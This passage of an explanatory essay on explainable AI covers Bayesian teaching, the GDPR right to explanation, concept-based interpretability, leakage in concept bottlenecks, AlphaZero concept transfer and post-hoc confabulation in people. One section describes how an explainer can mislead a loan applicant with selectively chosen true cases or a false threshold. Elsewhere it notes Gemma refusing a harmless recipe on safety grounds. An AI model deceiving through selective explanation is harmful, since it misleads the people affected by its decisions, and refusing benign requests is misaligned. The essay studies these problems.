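In the other study, 27 people played the commander and had to decide whether each plan was the best possible or merely workable. They won 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 points for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. But when the plan was already the best one on their own map and in theory needed no explanation, participants still requested one about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of planning, since people do not reliably spot the best route even on a correct map.

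A robot can also avoid explanations by doing what people expect, but in this study that made its plans less efficient. The robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that matched the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

Some participants who played the robot left out a correction when the robot had already carried out the plan. If the commander has just seen the robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can work out for herself that it is clear. Our applicant can learn from her refusal in the same way, but may draw the wrong lesson. If she is convinced that only income counts, she may conclude that 40,000 is too little.

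### Choosing evidence for a listener

A lender will seldom know exactly what an applicant believes, and she may be unsure herself. Bayesian teaching, a theory of how teachers choose examples, represents the listener's beliefs as probabilities. It has two steps, which *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out in general form. The explainer first works out how the listener would change her mind on receiving a message x:

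P_L(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(x | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is how strongly she believes a hypothesis θ beforehand, P(x | θ) is how likely she would think the message if θ were true, and the sum covers all the hypotheses she is considering. The explainer then favours messages that leave her with a high degree of belief in the hypothesis it wants to teach:

P_T(x | θ) ∝ P_L(θ | x)

Suppose that, after the lender refuses her a loan, the applicant gives a probability of 0.8 to "only income counts, and mine is too low" and 0.2 to "debt counts as well", which is the truth. The lender can show her one past decision. If it shows her a customer who got a loan with an income of 60, no missed payments and a debt of 10, her probability for the true hypothesis stays at 0.2, because both hypotheses make that approval equally likely.

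The lender might instead show her the neighbour, who has the same income and the same missed payment but a debt of only 2, and who also got a loan. Say she thinks this approval has a probability of 0.1 if only income counts and 0.8 if debt counts too. Her belief that debt counts becomes

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

Both cases are real, but she learns only from the neighbour's. If the lender chose between them in proportion to the beliefs they would produce, 0.2 and 0.67, it would show her the neighbour's case about 77% of the time.

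### Barn or flagpole

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested the theory on people who had to predict an image classifier's answers. In one trial they saw a photograph of a barn and had to say whether the network would label it "barn" or "flagpole". (It chose "flagpole".) For each photograph, the researchers selected two training images from each category. They picked the images that made a simulated listener most likely to arrive at the network's label:

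P(examples | photograph, label) ∝ f(label | photograph, examples)

The function f is the simulated listener. The researchers also added saliency maps to the images, choosing pixels by the same principle. Of the 631 participants, 66 saw the selected examples and the maps, and a control group of 76 saw only the photograph and the two category names. Each person made about 150 predictions and did not learn which were right.

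| Share of the network's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photographs the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Photographs the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network would classify images as they did. This assumption, called belief projection, was strongest for categories they knew well. The explanations weakened it, so people anticipated more of the network's mistakes but also expected some that it did not make.

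The overall gain of five percentage points partly reflects the choice of photographs, because the network was wrong on two thirds of them. If it were right 90% of the time and people's success on each kind of photograph stayed the same, people would predict 80.0% of its answers without explanations (0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5) and 75.4% with them. At these success rates, explanations improve prediction only when the network is right less than about 64% of the time. They could still be useful where an unnoticed mistake does much more harm than a false alarm.

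Showing examples made no significant difference by itself. Participants who saw well-chosen examples did better than those who saw randomly chosen ones, but only on photographs that the network classified correctly. The maps helped people foresee the network's errors but also made them doubt its correct answers. The examples may have failed to help with errors because the simulated listener was nearly a copy of the classifier, with only the last layer replaced. Such a listener may easily predict mistakes that a person would not expect.

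The theory in this form also treats the listener as someone who receives a message without replying. Weld and Bansal recommend a conversation, in which she can name a different comparison, ask for more detail, or change part of the input to see what happens. They also suggest that an explainer could learn about her background over many conversations, as some tutoring programs do. Her questions are also evidence of what she believes. If the applicant asks "Would I have got the loan with a salary of 45,000?", the lender can guess that she blames her income.

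### Convincing people without informing them

An explainer that knows what a listener believes can use that knowledge to mislead her. The Bayesian formula does not require the hypothesis θ to be true. Suppose the lender wants the applicant to keep thinking that only income counts. It can show her a customer with an income of 60 who has the same missed payment and debt of 20 as she does, and who got a loan with a score of 1.3. Say she thinks this approval has a probability of 0.9 if only income counts and 0.6 if debt counts too. Her belief that debt counts then falls from 0.2 to 0.12 / 0.84, or about 0.14, even though the lender has told her nothing false.

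Model reconciliation requires every correction to agree with the system's own model. Without that safeguard, the search would favour a lie, and so would a developer who scored explanations by how short and convincing they were. For the applicant who thinks only income counts, the shortest true explanation has two parts, but the lender could make her expect a refusal with a single false statement, that the threshold is 1.7.

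Training can create the same incentive without anyone intending to deceive, because the people whose ratings shape a language model may reward plausible explanations as readily as faithful ones. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation should convince people to accept a computer's conclusion or teach them what is most likely true. They cite research showing that users accept a program's decisions more readily when they come with an explanation. Hearing an explanation also makes a claim seem more probable, and another study they cite found this effect stronger when the explanation resembles earlier ones. A model could therefore gain credibility by giving the same kind of reason every time.

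Ratings do contain some information. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues let people choose between sets of examples. People clearly preferred helpful sets to misleading ones but only slightly preferred them to random ones, so a developer who relied on such choices would find it hard to tell helpful sets from random ones. Trust is a poor guide for another reason. In the rescue study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the study included no plan that would have failed, so we cannot tell whether the explanations would have led them to trust a robot whose plan was going to fail.

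A better test is to ask listeners to predict the system's decisions in new cases. Weld and Bansal propose calling a model interpretable to the degree that people can tell how a change in the input would change the output, and we can judge an explanation the same way. The applicant who believes in a threshold of 1.7 may be satisfied, but she would wrongly predict that she would still have been refused with a debt of 2, because her income gives her only 1.6. The lender's rule would give her 1.04 and approve her. The test needs to include cases that the misleading explanation gets wrong, and it should count the system's correct decisions and its mistakes separately, for the reason the barn experiment showed.

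### What a lender must tell an applicant in Europe

Under European data protection law, the listener is the person affected by the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, fully automated decision about them. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

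The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more because of trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and a second court, in Vienna, had to decide exactly what the company must tell her.

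An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the company's account. The court had reason to want a check, because it thought the information the company had already supplied suggested that she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite.

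The Court of Justice interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR in light of its wording, context and purpose. The GDPR allows people to give their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from meeting it. The Court added that the Vienna judges could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

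This ruling requires an explanation to be faithful, because it must describe what the company "actually applied", and to suit a member of the public who may want to object. Telling people what would have changed the result helps them object, but it can leave out a cause. In the version of our lending rule with the district penalty, the applicant scores 0.46. Without the penalty she would score 0.50 and still not get the loan, so a list of single changes that would have reversed the decision would not include her district. The Court's wider requirement does include it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the applicant must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how.

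When a company claims that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a second listener, the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake. An authority with expert staff could examine the formula and other customers' scores, which would be of little use to most applicants.

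Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a score. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. A business manual for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs, which lists credit scoring among its examples, warns that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge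 a decision, which is also the purpose the Court found in the GDPR.

The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, although amendments published that July postponed some of it. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays the first three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, so it is not delayed. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For credit scoring and the other uses Article 86 refers to, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that the right, though in force, does not yet cover any system.

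## The concepts an explanation is stated in

The lending rule was easy to put into words because income, debt and missed payments already meant something to the applicant. The same was true of MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that its makers had written with medical specialists. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "WHY" again brought up the rule that needed the first one's conclusion. These explanations were faithful, since MYCIN did reach its conclusions by applying the rules. Doctors could follow them because people had chosen every term.

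William Clancey, a computer scientist who had tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, showed in 1983 that the program's explanations were still incomplete because the rules did not include their justification. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently, but the rule didn't mention teeth. A student can follow the rule without knowing this, but a doctor who knows it can decide to break the rule when a child's life is at stake. Another rule applied to alcoholic patients over 17. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a reader could not tell that from the rule.

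Readable terms are therefore not enough for understanding, but an explanation needs them, and nobody chooses the terms in which a deep network computes. In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, the Google researcher Been Kim recalls that the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun considers networks very interpretable already, because anyone can look up the number at every node. Kim disagrees, because people describe a photograph by saying that it shows a dog with puffy hair, not by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

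### Finding a direction for a human concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to translate between the two vocabularies. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has m neurons, each picture's activations form a point in m-dimensional space. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped points.

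The next step is to measure what happens to the zebra score when the activations move a tiny distance ε in that direction:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations that photograph x produces at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. If the layer had only two neurons, v might be (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that, for one photograph, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so a small push towards stripes raises the zebra score. For another photograph, the slopes might be −1 and 0.5, which gives S = −0.2, so the same push lowers the score.

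The final score for the concept is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Even a set of unrelated pictures will produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" seemed important for zebras until it failed this test.

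Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" also mattered for aprons, though nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. To check the method against a known answer, they wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions then showed whether it had relied on the picture or the text. The concept scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

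In a medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, it responded to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, which is mild, it also responded to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. She could say this because the explanation used her own diagnostic terms.

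The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that slightly raises every zebra score gets the same 1.0 as a concept that decides every case. The direction may also represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs showed many suits. A high score for "CEO" might therefore reflect the network's sensitivity to suits.

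An analyst also has to think of a concept before she can test it. Kim told Quanta that doctors like this because they already have their own hypotheses. If they suspect that a cancer classifier reacts to a bluish tint in some images, they can test "blue". But the researchers on the pneumonia project worried most about the faults they had not thought of. Methods that split activations into large dictionaries of features don't require anyone to guess concepts in advance, though someone still has to work out what each feature means.

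### Deciding through named concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for our concepts, a developer can build a network that has to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the task into two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part of the network, g, takes the input x and estimates a list of named concepts, ĉ. The second part, f, uses only that list to produce the decision ŷ. For knee x-rays, the list had ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the decision was an arthritis grade. For photographs of birds, the list had 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the decision was one of 200 species.

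Koh and colleagues trained such networks in three ways. The independent version trains f on the true concepts that people recorded. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's estimates, mistakes included. The joint version trains g and f together and balances errors in the concepts against errors in the decision.

| Network | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
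|---|---|---|
| Standard, no named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the x-rays, all three versions that used named concepts did at least as well as the standard network. On the birds, they were between two and seven percentage points less accurate. These results give some support to Rudin's view that designers can build readability into image networks without losing accuracy, although the method depends on people labeling the concepts in thousands of training images.

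Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird attributes from the standard network with simple classifiers, much as one finds a concept activation vector. The classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the networks trained to predict the attributes. A network that isn't trained on attributes may identify birds well without representing wing colour in a form that is easy to extract.

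The design's main attraction is that a person can change an entry in the list and see how the decision changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can delete it and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the standard network. The same operation can test counterfactuals, such as whether the network would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not classified the joint space as narrow. But this test shows what affects the network's prediction, which may not affect the arthritis itself. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, the network can use it as evidence, and its explanation will mention it, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

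In a newer variant, the concepts are ordinary sentences. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a text classifier that makes the decision by reading a written caption of the image. For the twenty kinds of image the system most often got wrong, the researchers added to each caption one concept typical of the correct answer. Accuracy on flowers rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, and gains across datasets ranged from 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The added concept was a strong hint, since the researchers chose it by looking up the correct answer. The result shows that the classifier responds to words in the caption, but not that users would know which word to add.

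### Information that gets past the names

The second part of a bottleneck network receives only the named concepts, usually as a number for each, such as 0.93 for "bone spur". That number can contain information that the name does not suggest. Researchers call this leakage, and it means that a bottleneck does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the data contain no fours or fives, so the true answer to both is always no, which is useless for the task. Suppose the first part of the network gives "this is a 4" a score of 0.02 for every even digit and 0.01 for every odd one. The second part can then classify every digit correctly by labelling anything above 0.015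 as even.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ supply about the answer y, beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c supply:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty in bits. If odd and even digits are equally common, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty. The scores of 0.01 and 0.02 remove it all, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

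Experiments have produced the same effect. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data with deliberately uninformative concepts, but a network with graded concept scores still classified accurately. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should with uninformative concepts. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), some networks even exceed the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts.

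Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose the network gives an even digit a score of 0.02 for "this is a 4". The digit is not a 4, so a user sets the score to exactly 0. Her correction is right, but the network now classifies the digit as odd. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that human corrections can lower accuracy for this reason. Leakage could be more serious for a radiologist. The network might report a narrow joint space and no bone spurs, in terms she fully understands, while the exact scores also encode which hospital took the x-ray. The explanation she gets would then be plausible but not faithful.

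Rounding every score to yes or no removes the leak in the digit example, but Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that it works in general. Twenty yes-or-no entries have about a million possible combinations, so if some of the concepts are irrelevant to the task, a network can use them to encode other information. The concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. This was meant to recover lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that it tends to leak more. Checking every entry by hand is rarely practical, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds artificial tests for these networks, limits how many concepts a person may correct in each case. It notes that the benefit depends on which concepts people are asked to check.

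Leakage can still be informative. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if graded scores predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the list of concepts is probably wrong for the task and developers should look for better ones. They can usually do that by asking an expert, such as a radiologist or a birdwatcher, but if the network outperforms every expert, the missing concept may be one that no person has.

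### Chess ideas that people lacked

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It combines a deep network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

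They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve something that the program had learned only near the end of its training. For each one they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with inferior ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

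v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ are the activations t moves into the chosen line and zₜ⁻ those at the same point in a worse line. In other words, the good plan had to contain more of the concept than the bad plan. (For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the directions that qualified, they preferred those that used few neurons.

This procedure produced many candidates, and two filters removed nearly all of them. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated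 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then measured how well each set could reproduce the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢᴴ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᴬ‖²

The directions uᴴ come from human games and the directions uᴬ from AlphaZero's, and β and γ are the best-fitting multipliers. A positive result means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept more closely than those from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 in every thousand candidates passed both filters. "New" here means unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a player may still have had the idea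 before.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles in three phases. In the first phase, each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, gave each player different concepts, and did not tell the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

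| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Reported change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's final result as 7 out of 15, but the reported change fits 7 out of 16.) Together the players answered 13 of 52 questions correctly at first and 24 of 52 at the end. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, scored the same on three and got worse on two.

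In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated to e3. The extra move draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king's position. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

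The results suggest that people can learn from a network's concepts, but they are not conclusive, because only four players took part and no comparison group studied randomly chosen AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think experienced champions do that anyway. The evidence that particular concepts help is better for the student network, because that experiment included a comparison with random positions.

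The more serious limitation for explanation is that nobody could say what the players had learned. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, which would fit much good chess. They admit that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. They taught by example to avoid the need for words, and they chose champions as the players most likely to grasp the ideas. A patient or a loan applicant could not learn a network's concepts by studying dozens of examples as difficult as chess puzzles at world-championship level.

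### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such cases. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Their example is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game from a 2016 Go match, which surprised experts in a game AlphaGo went on to win. There may be a general idea behind the move, but people have no name for it. A description of every weight would be too detailed to use, and a summary of the program's behaviour would be too vague to predict much. Words that stay in use tend to have a level of detail between these extremes.

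Hewitt and colleagues also argue that familiar words mislead researchers. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways no one has yet examined.

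One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could capture any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and that without the word "house" we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words would be convenient. It does not establish the claim in their title, because we can still understand an idea that takes a paragraph to express.

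A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. To make a new word, the researchers add a token and train only its embedding, leaving every other weight unchanged. Each training example pairs a request that uses the new word with two responses, one that shows the intended meaning and one that does not.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model itself. Gemma, a small language model from Google, wrote several answers to each of many questions and scored them. The researchers then trained a new word, good_M, on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely good_M", but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not good_M". This revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, since refusals were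 often the ones it scored lowest. The difference in average scores was modest, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven behaviours, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what the words meant. It described the wrong-answer word as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on a definition.

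Hewitt and colleagues tested these descriptions by putting each one into the request in place of the new word and checking whether the behaviour stayed the same. Full descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the single synonyms that Gemma gave most often closed only 25%. The best-known result comes from an informal trial, in which Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to the models but not to people.

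The word "lack" passes a causal test because it does produce short answers, but a person who hears it as an explanation will learn nothing or get the wrong idea. A self-description therefore has to pass a test with human listeners as well as one with the model.

Some of the synonyms may also reflect the new words' initial embeddings more than anything learned in training. The researchers initialized some words from "accurate" and others from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that made it use "like" more often, they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The full descriptions are also hard to interpret, because Gemini wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. It could have inferred part of the meaning from how Gemma wrote, as the researchers suspect it did for the "like" word.

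Most of these words stand for things that people already understood. The closest to a machine's own concept was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples in its instructions. People can use the word to request these answers, but they still have to study them to find out what distinguishes them. Even when a word produces a behaviour on request, that doesn't show that the model used the same concept in an earlier decision.

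### Whether the gap will close by itself

This effort would be unnecessary if capable networks came to share our concepts anyway. One reason to expect this is that people and networks learn about the same world. If some ways of dividing it up are better for prediction, good learners should arrive at them independently. The strongest version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that different networks converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it among the core hypotheses of research on how networks work internally.

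Chess is a good test because AlphaZero never saw a human game and had no incentive to think as people do. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that they could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. The concepts became readable around the time in training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This is evidence for convergence between the network's concepts and ours. Language models should have a further advantage, since they learn from human writing, which ties their representations to our words from the start.

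Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found more mixed results in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This may be because the deeper layers use concepts that people lack, or because they discard information they no longer need once the network has nearly settled on a move. In either case, a human concept detected in the early layers may not be the one that decides the move.

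Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen. They argue that it narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that a system that surpasses us must know how to do things we don't. They also point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make no difference to a person but completely change a network's answer. Their argument about superhuman systems is not decisive, because a stronger player may use the same concepts as a weaker one but apply them more accurately or look further ahead. The grandmasters recognised the parts of AlphaZero's plans, such as luring a pawn forward or sacrificing a queen, but were surprised by how it combined them.

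Even if networks converged on the same concepts, people might not share them. "Lack" had the same effect on Gemma and Gemini, as we would expect if the two models share a concept that people don't. Both models come from Google, so the agreement may reflect similar training more than a general tendency. But it shows that two networks can agree on a meaning that no human would guess.

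## Reasons made up afterwards, by people and by language models

An explainer that shares every concept with its listener can still give the wrong reason if it has no access to what caused the decision. Norvig argued that people lack this access too, since they decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks. Psychologists began testing that claim long before people could question language models. Their basic method was to plant a cause and see whether people mentioned it, and researchers now test language models in much the same way.

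### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best pair and gave their reasons. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

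In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were cues for a target word. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students think of "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports bore little relation to the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue could have influenced.

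Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and the person typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

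People also reported being influenced by things that had not affected them. Students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that described the baby's messy crib, and 86% of them thought the description had made the scene more moving. But students who read the scene without it found it just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories picked up from their culture or from experience, rather than by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. In several of the experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. On this account, people will often be right, because the real cause is often both noticeable and plausible. For example, a driver who says she stopped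 because the light was changing is probably correct.

The experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also describe groups, so they do not show which individuals were wrong. If 10% of students name Tide without learning the word pair and 20% name it after learning the pair, about half of that 20% would have named it anyway, so a student who credited his mother may have been right.

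*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment, because introspection gives people access to the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not help anyone who wants an explanation. A loan applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants to know the cause, even if the loan officer has an accurate view of his own deliberations.

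### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when an individual makes up reasons afterwards. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

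In 354 such trials, participants noticed the swap immediately only 46 times, or 13%. Including every swap they reported later raises the figure to at most 26%. They caught no more swaps when the two faces looked very different. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when they were now holding a picture of a solemn woman, so their explanations sometimes reflected the real decision. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones.

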